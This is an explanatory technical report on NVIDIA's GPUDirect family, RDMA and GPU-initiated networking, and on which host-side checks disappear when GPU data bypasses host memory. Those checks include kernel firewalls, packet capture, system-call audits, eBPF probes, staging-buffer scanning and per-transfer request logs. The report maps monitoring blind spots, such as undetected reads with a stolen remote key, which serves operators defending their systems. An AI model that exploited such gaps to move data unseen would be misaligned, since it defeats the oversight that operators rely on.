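# GPUDirect and direct device-to-device transfers: what bypassing host memory changes for data isolation and monitoring

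## What is GPUDirect, and what did the host do before it?

GPUDirect is a family of techniques from the chip maker NVIDIA that let network cards, storage drives and other GPUs read and write a GPU's memory without first copying the data through the computer's main memory. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations in parallel and is used for most AI training and much scientific computing. NVIDIA promotes GPUDirect for its speed, because it reduces copying, delays and the central processor's work. Bypassing main memory also matters for security, because much of the software that keeps users' data separate or records where data moves runs on the central processor and works on data in main memory.

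### The parts of a GPU server

The host consists of one or two central processing units (CPUs), main memory and the operating system. The CPUs run the operating system and start other work. GPUs, network cards and drives plug into the host as devices, and each GPU has its own memory.

PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that links these parts, is arranged as a tree. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes the DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, in which pairs of GPUs share a PCIe switch, each switch connects to one of the two CPUs, and another link joins the CPUs. The tree meets each CPU at a unit called the root complex. A switch can pass data between two devices below it without sending the data up to the CPU. NVIDIA servers often also have separate GPU-to-GPU links, called NVLink.

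The PCIe bus has far less bandwidth than the GPU memory it connects to. Li and colleagues list a memory bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second for the V100, a GPU of that period, while NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage* (2019) puts the PCIe connection of the same generation at no more than 16. Both figures have since grown, but moving data across the bus unnecessarily is still slow.

Devices move data across the bus by direct memory access (DMA), in which an engine in the device reads or writes memory itself, so the CPU does not have to copy the data piece by piece. In an ordinary transfer, as NVIDIA points out, a driver on the CPU still has to send the engine its commands. The route the data takes is the data path, and the steps that set up and start the transfer are the control path. GPUDirect changed the data path first and the control path years later.

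A device can reach another device's memory only if that memory has an address on the bus. Each PCIe device has at most six base address registers (BARs), each of which can define a window of bus addresses that map to the device. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a device reads and writes another device's window the same way it reads and writes main memory. A network card can therefore access GPU memory as another range of addresses, and most of the engineering in GPUDirect goes into giving the card the right addresses.

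A device that can write to any address can overwrite the operating system. Computers usually protect against this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit on the CPU's side of the bus. It translates the addresses that devices use and blocks any that the operating system has not allowed, much as the CPU's memory management unit restricts ordinary programs.

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA across a network. *RDMA and InfiniBand*, documentation from the GPU server rental company CoreWeave, compares it with an ordinary internet-style transfer, in which the kernel, the core of the operating system, receives the data, works out which program should have it, wakes that program and copies the data into its buffer. The data crosses main memory at least twice. With RDMA, the network card puts the data directly into the program's memory without involving the kernel. The sender can even read or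 write the other machine's memory without using that machine's CPU. GPUDirect works on the two kinds of network that carry most RDMA traffic: InfiniBand, which supercomputers have long used, and RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet.

### The route through host memory

Suppose a program has a buffer in the memory of a GPU and wants it in the memory of a GPU in another server. Before GPUDirect, on an InfiniBand network, the buffer travelled like this:

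1. The GPU wrote the data into a region of host memory that belonged to the GPU's driver.
2. The CPU copied the data into another region of host memory, which belonged to the network card's driver.
3. The network card read that region by DMA and sent the contents.
4. The card in the receiving server wrote the data into its region of that server's host memory.
5. The CPU there copied the data into the GPU driver's region.
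6. The receiving GPU's memory took in the data from there.

The description of the sending half comes from *NVIDIA GPUDirect Technology* (2010), a brief by Mellanox, a network-card maker that NVIDIA later bought. The receiving half mirrors it. The regions of host memory in the middle are called staging buffers, or bounce buffers.

The program had to copy data from one region of host memory to another only because the GPU and RDMA drivers could not share a buffer. A device can use DMA only on pinned memory, which the operating system will not move. Daoud and Romanovsky (2017) explain in *Asynchronous Peer-to-Peer Device Communication* that each driver pinned its own buffers, and that the RDMA driver could not pin memory the GPU had allocated.

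How much did staging cost? NVIDIA's *Benchmarking GPUDirect RDMA on Modern Server Platforms*, from October 2014, has a simple estimate for small messages. A copy between GPU and host memory could easily take 8 microseconds, and InfiniBand needed 1.3 microseconds from host to host. One GPU copy at each end gives 2 × 8 + 1.3, or about 17 microseconds, against 1.9 for the direct route. (The estimate leaves out the copies between drivers, which had gone by then.)

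On a server with Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, direct transfers kept their advantage only for messages up to 400 or 500 kilobytes, because the network card could read GPU memory at no more than 3.7 gigabytes per second, while transfers between the two hosts' main memories ran at 12.3. NVIDIA attributed the limit to the host platform, mainly the PCIe interface built into the CPU. When the GPU and the card sat under a common PCIe switch, the read rate rose to about 7 gigabytes per second. These machines are old, so the figures should not be applied to current ones. But a transfer can avoid host memory and still pass through the CPU chip, which matters for access controls.

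### Why the host was there, and what it could see

Transfers went through the host because the GPU and network drivers could not share a buffer. Nothing in this history suggests that anyone routed them that way to monitor them. When NVIDIA (2009) announced its first remedy, jointly with Mellanox, it described the CPU's role in starting and managing transfers as a property of the "system architecture", and a customer quoted in the announcement called network communication a bottleneck.

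When data passed through the host, software there could monitor or filter it at several points. On an ordinary network connection, the kernel handles every packet, so operating-system firewalls and packet-capture programs work there. A staging buffer briefly holds the content in host memory, where a sufficiently privileged program can read, copy or scan it. When the CPU issues each transfer, a tool can log the request's source, destination, size and time without reading the content.

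That last position is the best documented in the literature, though in work on performance tools rather than security tools. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026), a paper about a tracing system for RDMA, reviews existing tools for monitoring GPU communication and finds that several of them record library calls and helper threads on the CPU. These tools miss any transfer that a program on the GPU starts itself. A security monitor that hooks the same calls would also miss these transfers.

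Before GPUDirect, the InfiniBand card in the six steps above already sent and received data without the kernel, so a firewall in the operating system would have missed that traffic in 2009 too. However, the content still passed through host memory, and the CPU still requested every transfer.

### The family, by what each member removes

The first version of GPUDirect, which NVIDIA announced on 18 November 2009 for release from the second quarter of 2010, let the GPU and the InfiniBand card share one pinned region of host memory. This removed only the CPU's copy between regions (steps 2 and 5), and the data still went through host memory. Mellanox said the change cut communication time by 30%. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 4.0 Overview* (2011) can mislead because it summarizes this version as direct access to GPU memory for other companies' devices, which fits the later GPUDirect RDMA much better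 than the shared buffer that Mellanox describes.

Peer-to-peer transfers followed, as GPUDirect 2.0. NVIDIA's *New CUDA 4.0 Release Makes Parallel Programming Easier* (2011) announced them on 28 February as part of CUDA, the company's programming platform for GPUs, and the final version of CUDA 4.0 came out that May. Until then, moving data between two GPUs in one server took one copy into main memory and another out of it. GPUDirect 2.0 replaced these with a single copy directly across the PCIe bus. A program on one GPU could also read and write individual values in the other's memory without a separate copy command. Today the same function also runs over NVLink.

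GPUDirect RDMA removed host memory from network transfers between GPUs. It arrived with the Kepler generation of GPUs and CUDA 5.0 in October 2012, according to the revision history in NVIDIA (2012). Mellanox's InfiniBand software added support in January 2014. The network card now reads the sending GPU's memory through its BAR window, and the card at the other end writes directly into the receiving GPU's memory, so the data is no longer copied through host memory. NVIDIA also lists video-capture devices and storage adapters among the devices that can use the mechanism. According to NVIDIA's guide, the GPU and the device it exchanges data with must share the same PCIe root complex.

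GPUDirect Storage does the same for files, removing the bounce buffer between a drive and the GPU. Newburn and Thompson, of NVIDIA, introduced a proof of concept for the company's GTC conference in 2019, and the release notes for version 1.0 are dated June 2021 (NVIDIA, 2021). GPUDirect for Video, also part of the GPUDirect family, moves frames between capture equipment and GPUs and runs only on Windows.

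In all of these, the CPU still starts the transfer. GPUDirect Async changes that to two different degrees, which are easy to confuse. Newburn (2023), in *Initiate from the accelerator*, separates preparing a transfer (writing the request) from triggering it (telling the device to go ahead). In the version that Daoud and Romanovsky presented in March 2017, the CPU prepares and queues the request, and the GPU triggers the transfer once it has finished its calculation. The CPU therefore has the details of what will be sent but no longer controls when.

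In the later version, called GPU-initiated networking, a program running on the GPU does both. NVIDIA described it in November 2022 for NVSHMEM, a library through which GPUs in different servers read and write each other's memory. The feature had first appeared in version 2.6.0 of the library. Previously, the GPU wrote a description of the transfer to host memory, and a helper thread on the CPU, called the proxy, read it, wrote the actual request and notified the network card. Now the GPU writes the request into a queue in its own memory and notifies the card by writing to one of the card's registers, called the doorbell. NVIDIA again made the change for speed. With 8-byte messages, the proxy could manage about 1.7 million operations per second, however much work the GPU gave it. Without the proxy, the rate reached 180 million, close to the card's limit of 215 million. With large messages,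 both methods could use the network's full bandwidth, so an operator who wants to keep the CPU involved loses the most speed where programs exchange many small messages.

Newburn's scheme also includes GPU-initiated storage, but in 2023 this was a research prototype on a single server, not a committed product.

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, has close equivalents. Li and colleagues name ROCn-RDMA as AMD's counterpart to GPUDirect RDMA. AMD's rocSHMEM library supports GPU-initiated networking, but RCCL, its library for collective operations among many GPUs, still relied on CPU proxy threads when Baydamirli and Unat described it in 2026. Whether the CPU issues the transfers therefore depends on the library as well as the hardware.

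### Three bypasses

People often use "bypassing the CPU" to mean at least three different things. RDMA removes the operating system from the data path. GPUDirect RDMA also removes host memory from the path. GPU-initiated networking also lets the GPU start transfers instead of the CPU. Even suppliers use the terms loosely. CoreWeave describes GPUDirect RDMA as direct access between the main memories of two computers, but that is plain RDMA, which leaves the data where host software can read it.

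| Route between GPUs in two servers | Kernel handles the data? | Data in host memory? | What starts each transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network connection with staging | Yes | Yes | CPU |
| RDMA with staging | No | Yes | CPU |
| GPUDirect RDMA | No | No | CPU |
| GPUDirect Async, CPU-prepared | No | No | CPU writes the request, GPU triggers it |
| GPU-initiated networking | No | No | GPU |

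The remedy for an operator who can no longer monitor traffic depends on which row applies. Logging CPU requests still works under GPUDirect RDMA but fails under GPU-initiated networking. Scanning staging buffers fails under both.

In every row, the host still does the setup. Before any data can move, software on the CPU has to pin the memory, register it with the network card and create the queues. For GPU memory, the pinning goes through NVIDIA's kernel driver. NVIDIA notes that transfers can then run without entering the kernel again, and for speed it advises programs to leave memory pinned after a transfer finishes. The kernel may therefore take part only once, at the start of a job.

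## How does a network card read and write GPU memory?

Before any transfer, the host registers a buffer. Registration gives the card the buffer's bus addresses and creates the keys that let other machines use the buffer. That access lasts until the registration ends.

### Registration

For a buffer in GPU memory, the setup runs like this:

1. The program allocates the buffer through CUDA. CUDA keeps GPU memory and main memory in separate ranges of virtual addresses, so a communication library can find out which kind of memory a pointer refers to.
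2. The library asks the network card's driver to register the buffer, and passes on its starting address and length.
3. The card's driver has to get the pages pinned. Linux has functions that pin main memory, but they do not work for GPU memory. NVIDIA's kernel driver therefore pins the pages and returns their bus addresses.
4. The card's driver stores the addresses in a translation table for the card, so that later requests can use the program's own virtual addresses.
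5. The driver returns two keys. The program's own requests carry the local key, and a remote machine has to present the remote key.
6. The program sends the buffer's address and remote key to the other machine over a separate connection.

The first three steps follow NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*, the web edition of its developer guide. NVIDIA gives an ordinary Linux socket as an example for the last step, so the keys may well pass through the kernel even though the data never will. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication among many GPUs and the usual choice in AI training, can do all these steps for a whole job at once. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each process contributes a buffer and receives the remote keys for all the other processes' buffers.

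NVIDIA's driver typically maps GPU memory onto the bus in pages of 64 kilobytes, so a 1 GiB buffer needs 16,384 pages. The mapping covers whole pages, including any other data the program has placed beside a small buffer. The network card enforces the exact limit on what a remote machine can reach by checking each request against the registered start address and length.

The size of the BAR window also limits how much memory a program can register. On Kepler GPUs, the window could be as small as 256 MB, of which 32 MB was reserved for the driver. Some data-centre GPUs have windows of 16 GB or more.

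Pinning can take milliseconds, far longer than a small transfer, so libraries keep a cache of registered buffers and drop the least recently used ones when space runs short. The card may therefore still have access to buffers that the program stopped using long ago.

NVIDIA's driver normally lets only the process that owns GPU memory pin it for another device. An older method, deprecated since CUDA 6.0 but still available, relies on two numbers called tokens. Any caller that has both tokens, even through a leak, can map the corresponding GPU memory without further checks. One token is a random 64-bit number, which makes guessing impractical.

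### When the program frees the memory first

A program can free a buffer, or crash, while the network card still has it registered. Without a safeguard, the card would keep the old bus addresses after the GPU driver gave the memory to another program, and the next incoming write could overwrite that program's data.

As a safeguard, a driver that pins GPU pages has to supply a callback function, which NVIDIA's driver calls when it needs to reclaim the pages. The card's driver then waits for outstanding DMA to finish and deletes its references to the pages. NVIDIA's driver removes the mapping only after the function returns, so the safeguard depends on the card's driver having stopped the card from accessing the pages by then.

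The mechanism has had at least one serious bug. In some driver releases from the R515 to the R535 branches, the callback could run at the same time as an ordinary request to unpin the same memory and cause a null-pointer error in the kernel. The fix also added separate functions for "persistent" mappings, which have no callback and, according to NVIDIA, don't need one.

A communication library that caches memory registrations needs to check that they are still valid, because CUDA may reuse a virtual address, even for memory on a different GPU. If the library checked only the address, it could use a registration for memory that has been freed. It can avoid this by intercepting calls that allocate or free CUDA memory, or by comparing an identifier that changes whenever a program reallocates the buffer.

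NVIDIA's guide describes the callback only for the company's own peer-to-peer functions (NV-P2P). It describes no equivalent for dma-buf, so the sequence above may not apply to dma-buf transfers.

### nvidia-peermem and dma-buf

The network card and the GPU have separate kernel drivers, which must exchange addresses. Linux provides two ways for them to do this.

The older route uses nvidia-peermem, a kernel module that has come with NVIDIA's GPU driver since CUDA 11.4. It connects the NV-P2P functions to PeerDirect, an interface in the InfiniBand software. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, the operator has to patch the kernel or install the Mellanox networking package to get PeerDirect, and then load the module by hand. PeerDirect releases from 5.1 onwards had a locking bug that could freeze the kernel. Some later releases include a mitigation, which nvidia-peermem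 turns on. If dma-buf is unavailable, leaving the module unloaded is a crude way to block direct transfers, because the card then cannot register GPU memory and the data has to go through the host.

With dma-buf, the program gets a handle to a range of GPU memory from CUDA and passes the handle to the network card's driver. That driver uses it to get the addresses from the GPU driver. Because dma-buf is a general Linux mechanism for sharing buffers, this method needs neither PeerDirect nor the extra module.

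Both routes give the network card bus addresses for GPU pages, so neither is obviously safer for the data. Different kernel code handles the request in each route, so an operator could log or refuse it at a different point in each.

The older route is still in use. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (2026), a study of language-model inference, ran on a production cluster of H100 GPUs. The cluster's operators had tried the open-source version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, but it made the servers unstable, so they went back to the closed driver and the older GPUDirect RDMA path. This is only one site, but it shows that a system with recent hardware may not use dma-buf.

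The CUDA 13 documentation contains a deprecation notice for NV-P2P that applies only to Tegra, NVIDIA's family of embedded chips. Blackwell-generation Tegra chips do not support the NV-P2P functions, and Orin, an earlier generation, loses them in CUDA 14.0. The notice sets no end date for server GPUs. Its wording is unchanged in the 21 May 2026 edition, which still has a chapter on using nvidia-peermem. One line describes a device attribute for GPUDirect RDMA support as true only on Orin. Taken literally, this would exclude every server GPU and contradict the rest of the guide.

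### One write from start to finish

*GPU-Initiated Communication* (Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how NVIDIA's ConnectX cards carry out a transfer when both buffers are registered and the CPU starts it.

Each end of the connection has a queue pair. The sending program writes a work request into its send queue, a ring of slots in memory. The request contains the operation (here a write), the local and remote addresses, the length and the keys. The program then updates a counter in memory and writes eight bytes to the card's doorbell register. Those bytes identify the queue pair and the request's place in the queue. A monitor that recorded only doorbell writes could detect that something was sent and on which connection, but it would have to read the queue to get the addresses and length.

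The card fetches the request, looks up the local buffer in its translation table and reads the data from the sending GPU by DMA. The route depends on the server's layout and ACS settings, which can send traffic between devices up to the root complex. On NVIDIA's GB200, which joins GPUs to a CPU called Grace, the tested card shared no PCIe switch with the GPU. The data passed through the CPU chip to reach the card, but not through host memory.

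The sending card divides the data into packets, the first of which carries the remote address, the length and the remote key. The receiving card checks that the key belongs to a registration that allows remote writes and covers the whole address range. If so, it translates the address and writes the data into the receiving GPU's memory by DMA. Otherwise, it rejects the write.

Once the receiving card has acknowledged the data, the sending card puts an entry in its completion queue for the program to read. For an eight-byte write on an H200 GPU, this entry appeared 3.3 microseconds after the doorbell. A plain RDMA write creates no such entry on the receiving host, so if the program there needs to know that data has arrived, the sender has to signal it, for instance by changing a value that the program keeps checking.

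NVIDIA warns that even then, a program already running on the receiving GPU may read old values, part of the new data, or values out of order until the CPU makes a CUDA call that synchronizes memory. Libraries for GPU-initiated networking handle this in their own waiting functions. A content scanner running on the GPU would also need to handle it.

### When the GPU writes the request

The CPU still handles the setup. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes software for training language models, points out that requests from the GPU still need registered memory.

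First, the queues usually move into GPU memory, where GPU code can fill them. The card reaches them the same way it reaches the data, through nvidia-peermem or dma-buf.

The doorbell is a hardware register on the card, so it cannot be moved. Instead, software on the CPU maps the page that contains it into the GPU's address space, and GPU code can then ring the doorbell with an ordinary memory write. Registration through dma-buf only gives the card access to GPU memory, whereas this mapping gives the GPU access to a register on the card. Baydamirli and colleagues call the mapping a potential security hazard, and NVIDIA's kernel module allows it only if the administrator sets the PeerMappingOverride option.

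Once the mapping is in place, GPU threads write the work request, make sure it is visible to the card, ring the doorbell and read the completion entry. The transfer itself proceeds as before, with the same key check at the other end.

An operator can refuse the doorbell mapping and still let the GPU write requests. In NVSHMEM's "CPU-assisted" mode, the GPU writes a request and a host thread rings the doorbell for it. One of the clusters that Baydamirli and colleagues used, with 100 servers of four H100s each, had no doorbell mapping. A host thread there reached 257 million messages per second, while a GPU ringing its own doorbells on an H200 system reached 260 million. Going through the host thread added between 2.6 and 5.8 microseconds to each completed write. SigmaTrace, the tracing system for RDMA, also puts a host thread between the GPU and the doorbell.

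Hamidouche and colleagues at NVIDIA use the name GPU-initiated networking for two designs in NCCL. In one, the GPU programs the network card directly. In the other, the GPU hands a 64-byte description of the transfer to a CPU proxy like the one in NVSHMEM. The description includes the source, destination and size, so the CPU has these details before any data moves. Knowing that a system uses GPU-initiated networking is therefore not enough to tell whether the host can log a transfer.

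Hamidouche and colleagues list inspection and tracing on the host as an advantage of the proxy, whereas the direct design can be inspected and traced only with tools on the GPU. NCCL chooses between the two at startup based on the hardware, but the application can override the choice with an environment variable. An operator who depends on the proxy for logging would have to block the direct design somewhere the application cannot change, such as the doorbell mapping.

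In NVIDIA's 2022 measurements, the proxy was about a hundred times slower than the direct design for tiny messages. Newer results are much closer. On H100s, Hamidouche and colleagues measured a round trip of 16.7 microseconds for small messages with the direct design and 18.0 with the proxy, and the two converged for large messages. Baydamirli and colleagues wrote a minimal version of each design to remove library overhead. On H200s, their tuned proxy completed an eight-byte write in 4.10 microseconds, compared with 4.03 with the direct design, and its round trip was shorter (5.9 microseconds compared with 6.9).

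The proxy needs its own CPU core, and its rate for tiny messages depends heavily on the platform. On the H200 system, proxies sent about a tenth of the 250 million messages per second that NVSHMEM reached without one. On GB200, the best proxy reached 140 million messages per second, compared with 156 million without one. With 7-kilobyte messages, the size of one token's data in the language model DeepSeek-V3, nearly every design used more than 90% of the H200 system's network bandwidth.

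### A 1 GiB buffer, three ways

In this example, a 1 GiB buffer is sent from a GPU on one server to a GPU on another in a single RDMA request. Registration is complete and the data is ready. The staged route is the one that remained after 2010, with one shared staging buffer in each server. A crossing is one movement of the entire buffer over a server's internal links, between a device and the memory it reads or writes.

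| | Staged | Direct, CPU issues the request | GPU-initiated, no proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies placed in host memory | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossings in the two servers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| CPU actions at the sender | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| CPU actions at the receiver | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On the staged route, the sending CPU starts the copy into host memory, confirms that it has finished, writes the request, rings the doorbell and reads the completion. The receiving CPU detects that the data has arrived, starts the copy into the GPU and confirms that it has finished. The direct route removes both copies, so the sending CPU only writes the request, rings the doorbell and reads the completion. The receiving CPU only has to detect the arrival, so that it can launch the GPU work that uses the data.

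Real libraries rarely send 1 GiB in one piece. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses version 2.19.1 of the NCCL library, whose network buffers hold 512 KiB. With buffers of that size, a CPU thread sends the example's 1 GiB in 2,048 pieces, and a log of those requests would have 2,048 entries instead of the one in the table. This version also copies data through an intermediate buffer even when the card can reach GPU memory directly. In that case the buffer is in GPU memory, so the extra copy does not make the data more visible to the host.

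For a rough idea of the time, *fabric-lib* (2025), a library for moving data between language-model servers, reached 378 gigabits per second with 32 MiB writes between H100 servers with 400-gigabit cards. At that rate, 1 GiB takes about 23 milliseconds. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) provides copy speeds for GB200 and its predecessor, GH200:

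| | GPU to host | Host to GPU | Both copies of 1 GiB | Staged total, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 | 67 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 24 ms | 47 ms |
| GB200 | 193 GB/s | 211 GB/s | 11 ms | 33 ms |

The totals are estimates because they combine measurements from different machines. They suggest that simple staging would double the time on GH200 and increase it by nearly half on GB200. Both systems have a special fast link between CPU and GPU. Over ordinary PCIe 5.0, which carries at most about 63 GB/s each way, the two copies would take at least 34 milliseconds.

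Software can hide most of the copying time by copying one piece while the card sends another. With 512 KiB pieces on GH200, only the first copy out and the last copy in would not overlap with sending, which would add about 12 microseconds in total. This is the ideal case, and it requires many pieces in flight at once. Single 256 KiB writes in *fabric-lib* reached only 116 gigabits per second.

However, overlap does not reduce the load on host memory. Each server in the cluster that Hamidouche and colleagues used has eight 400-gigabit cards for GPU traffic. Together, the cards send 400 gigabytes per second at full speed. Staging would write every byte to host memory and read it back, which would take 800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The server's two Intel processors have a combined theoretical bandwidth of about 614. Their caches might absorb part of the traffic, but receiving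 data at full speed would add another 800. An operator could probably stage one GPU's traffic with a modest load on host memory, but not the traffic of a whole server at full network speed.

### Measured gains over staging

Direct comparisons on current hardware are scarce. The cleanest recent one is in *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which tested a prototype network card that prepares data for machine learning as it arrives from remote storage. Sending the data straight to the GPU saved 20 to 135 microseconds compared with passing it through host memory first. This saving is large for a small message but hardly noticeable in a 1 GiB transfer.

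*Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication* (2024) found a much larger difference in bandwidth on supercomputers, with simple staging up to ten times slower than the direct routes. But those GPUs were in the same server, where a direct route can be a very fast dedicated link. The penalty should be smaller between servers, where the network limits bandwidth.

Two other results are relevant, but neither isolates the delay from staging data in host memory. Hanafy, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits of Hardware-Accelerated Communication in Model-Serving Applications*, found that GPUDirect RDMA cut the time to answer a request by 15 to 50% compared with TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, on a small A2 GPU with a 25-gigabit network card. Part of that gain came from bypassing the kernel. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), on Meta's data centres, reports that the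 extra copying in standard NCCL can double the time of a transfer between servers. The comparison was not with staging in host memory, so the result only shows how much time copying can add in general.

NCCL still uses host memory for some traffic. Its low-latency protocol for small messages keeps the intermediate buffer there because the CPU can check host memory for new data much faster than it can check GPU memory. The protocol sends four bytes of flag with every four bytes of data, so it cannot exceed half the peak bandwidth. Hu and colleagues put its bandwidth at 25 to 50% of the peak and attribute this to the loss of GPUDirect RDMA, which cannot be the whole explanation given that limit. NCCL may also go through host memory between two GPUs in one server if they are attached to different CPUs, since some CPUs handle direct traffic between devices badly.

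*DualPath* (2026), a system for language-model inference, deliberately loads intermediate results from storage into host memory before the network card copies them into the GPU. This takes longer than reading them directly with GPUDirect Storage, but all the traffic then passes through the card, which can prioritize the messages that the model is waiting for.

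## Which checks and records are lost when data skips host memory?

Of the three bypasses, RDMA removes most of the checks that are lost, and GPUDirect and GPU-initiated networking remove a few more. All the checks worked together only on the oldest route, which used a staging buffer and an ordinary network connection, so that route is the fairest baseline.

### Checks that RDMA removes

A kernel firewall checks only the packets that the kernel handles, so its rules never apply to RDMA traffic. It can still block the ordinary socket that two programs use to exchange keys, but the programs may have another way to do so.

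Packet capture fails for the same reason. Tools such as tcpdump and Wireshark get a copy of each packet from the kernel. *Implications and Limitations of Securing an InfiniBand Network*, Mireles's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, found that many common tools could not capture InfiniBand traffic between two hosts. Some cards have their own traffic sniffer, which does not depend on the kernel handling the packets.

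A system-call audit logs the requests programs make to the kernel. A program has to make such a request to send data over an ordinary connection, and Linux can record the process, the user and the time. With RDMA, the program typically starts a transfer by writing directly to the card's registers, with no system call, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Userspace verbs access*. The audit log then includes the setup but not the transfers.

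Kernel probes based on eBPF give more detail than an audit log. These probes are small programs that an operator can run at chosen points in the kernel. For example, a probe on the function that sends data over TCP can read the destination, the size and some of the content. An RDMA transfer never calls that function, so the probe does not run. Probes on the functions that create queues and register memory still work, but they run only during setup.

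The kernel can also encrypt packets before they leave the server, usually with the IPsec protocol. Diamond, Graham and Clark point out that this forces the data through the CPU, which RDMA is designed to avoid. Diamond (2022) argues in *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* that kernel bypass makes new security software necessary. With a staging buffer, a program could still encrypt the data in host memory before the network card sent it. Under GPUDirect RDMA, the GPU or the network card has to do the encryption.

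These losses come from RDMA, and direct access to GPU memory does not always cause them. With device memory TCP, a Linux feature, the kernel still processes packet headers while the network card puts the payload in GPU memory.

### What GPUDirect and GPU-initiated networking add

With plain RDMA, a scanner could still inspect content in the host-memory staging buffer, but GPUDirect RDMA removes that buffer. Even with plain RDMA, scanning is difficult at high speeds. At 400 gigabits per second, new data fills a 512 KiB buffer in about 10 microseconds, so a scanner has to delay each transfer or miss most of the content.

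Snapshots of host memory also capture less when transfers bypass it. An investigator can copy a server's main memory after an incident, and the software that runs virtual machines can copy their memory. When data is staged through host memory, a snapshot contains whatever pieces were in the buffers at that moment. Under GPUDirect RDMA, it contains none of the payload, but it still contains the program's own memory. If the CPU issues the requests and the send queue is in host memory, the snapshot may also include the addresses and lengths of recent transfers. GPU-initiated networking usually moves that queue into GPU memory, which a host memory snapshot doesn't cover.

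The log of requests is also lost when the GPU issues them without a proxy. Baydamirli and Unat explain that these requests are ordinary memory reads and writes that look like all the others in the GPU program, so a host tool has no function call to hook. SigmaTrace recovers the log at the doorbell.

Even a complete log of CPU requests on the server that holds the data omits RDMA reads, because only the reader's host can log them. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) warns that someone with a stolen remote key could copy data out at high speed without detection, because no software checks the individual operations. The same risk applies to main memory, but GPUDirect RDMA also lets a remote machine read data directly from GPU memory, whereas staging required that data to be copied to host memory first.

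| Checkpoint on the host | What removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel firewall | RDMA | Rules for ordinary sockets, including those used to exchange keys |
| Packet capture through the kernel | RDMA | Capture on the card or in the network |
| System-call audit of transfers | RDMA | Entries for opening the card and setting up queues and memory |
| eBPF probes on network traffic | RDMA | Probes on the kernel's setup functions |
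| Encryption by the kernel | RDMA | Encryption by the program, the GPU or the card |
| Content inspection in a staging buffer | GPUDirect RDMA | Inspection on the GPU or the card |
| Payload in snapshots of host memory | GPUDirect RDMA | Program memory and, in some designs, recent requests |
| Log of each transfer request | GPU-initiated networking without a proxy | Setup records and the card's totals |

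Only the last three rows apply to copies between GPUs in the same server. Those copies were never network traffic, so the firewall never checked them and packet-capture tools never recorded them.

### What the kernel still knows

To use an RDMA card, a program has to open a device file, and the kernel checks whether the program has permission. An administrator can restrict the file to certain users, but the Linux kernel documentation suggests that wider access may be appropriate because the interface should be safe for unprivileged programs. On a server that allows wider access, the permission check excludes few people.

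The program then sends its setup commands through this file. The kernel records which process owns each queue pair and memory registration, so that it can stop other processes from using them and clean up when their owner exits. Romanovsky's *rdma-resource(8)* (2017), a Linux manual page, describes a command that lists these objects and can filter some of them by process or network address. The command shows only the current state, so an operator who wants a history has to run it repeatedly or log the setup commands as they happen.

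The Linux kernel's limit on pinned memory probably does not apply to GPU memory. The kernel counts how much main memory a process has pinned and enforces a maximum for unprivileged processes, but NVIDIA's driver pins GPU memory without using the Linux functions on which this count depends.

Linux can also check which part of an InfiniBand network a program may use. Administrators divide these networks into partitions, and each packet carries a 16-bit number that identifies its partition. *SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA* (Jurgens, 2016) proposed adding this check to SELinux, a Linux system for mandatory access rules. Because the kernel does not handle the data, it has to check access when a program prepares a queue pair and specifies the partition it wants. The kernel also keeps a list of which queue pairs use which partition so that it can apply later policy changes to existing connections.

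In a later version of the patches, *selinux*, the code for this check adds the partition number and the network's address prefix to the audit entry, but nothing about the data. The check needs configuration. The default policy quoted in Red Hat Bugzilla allows administrators and staff users to use the default partition and any unlabeled partition.

The kernel checks little even during setup. *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel records that a process has created a queue pair, but not how much of the card's internal memory each tenant uses. The standard kernel can cap the total number of RDMA objects for a group of processes, but it has no security hook for approving or refusing each new object.

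Wang and colleagues showed that one tenant can slow another on a 100-gigabit card. One tenant was sending data at 91.5 gigabits per second when another created 100 queue pairs and sent small messages through them. The first tenant's rate fell to 3.3 gigabits per second, although the link was less than half full. The new queue pairs had pushed the first tenant's connection data out of the card's cache. The kernel had a record of every queue pair but no indication that anything was wrong. The cache is on the card, so the same should happen whether the data comes from main memory or a GPU.

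All these records belong to whoever controls the kernel. If a customer rents a virtual machine with direct control of a network card, the setup commands go from the customer's kernel to the card. The provider then loses the setup records too, unless the card or the network keeps its own. Wang and colleagues exclude this case from their design because the commands bypass any host software that could enforce a rule.

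### Why setup records do not show what was sent

Suppose a training job on 16 servers registers its GPU buffers on the first day and runs for three weeks. The kernel can record which processes created queue pairs, how much memory they registered and, in many cases, which machines they connected to. Those records are enough to tell which machines the job may exchange data with. But the program can refill the same buffers millions of times without another setup command, so the records would be the same whether it sent training updates or a full copy of the model.

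The network card's counters also record the total volume of traffic. For NVIDIA's cards, the Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023) lists counters for the RDMA packets and bytes that each virtual port has sent and received. The counters for ordinary traffic on those ports exclude RDMA, so a monitoring tool that reads only those would miss nearly everything a GPU job sends. On InfiniBand, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Interface* (2026), the RDMA counters are available only through sysfs, a set of status files that Linux provides.

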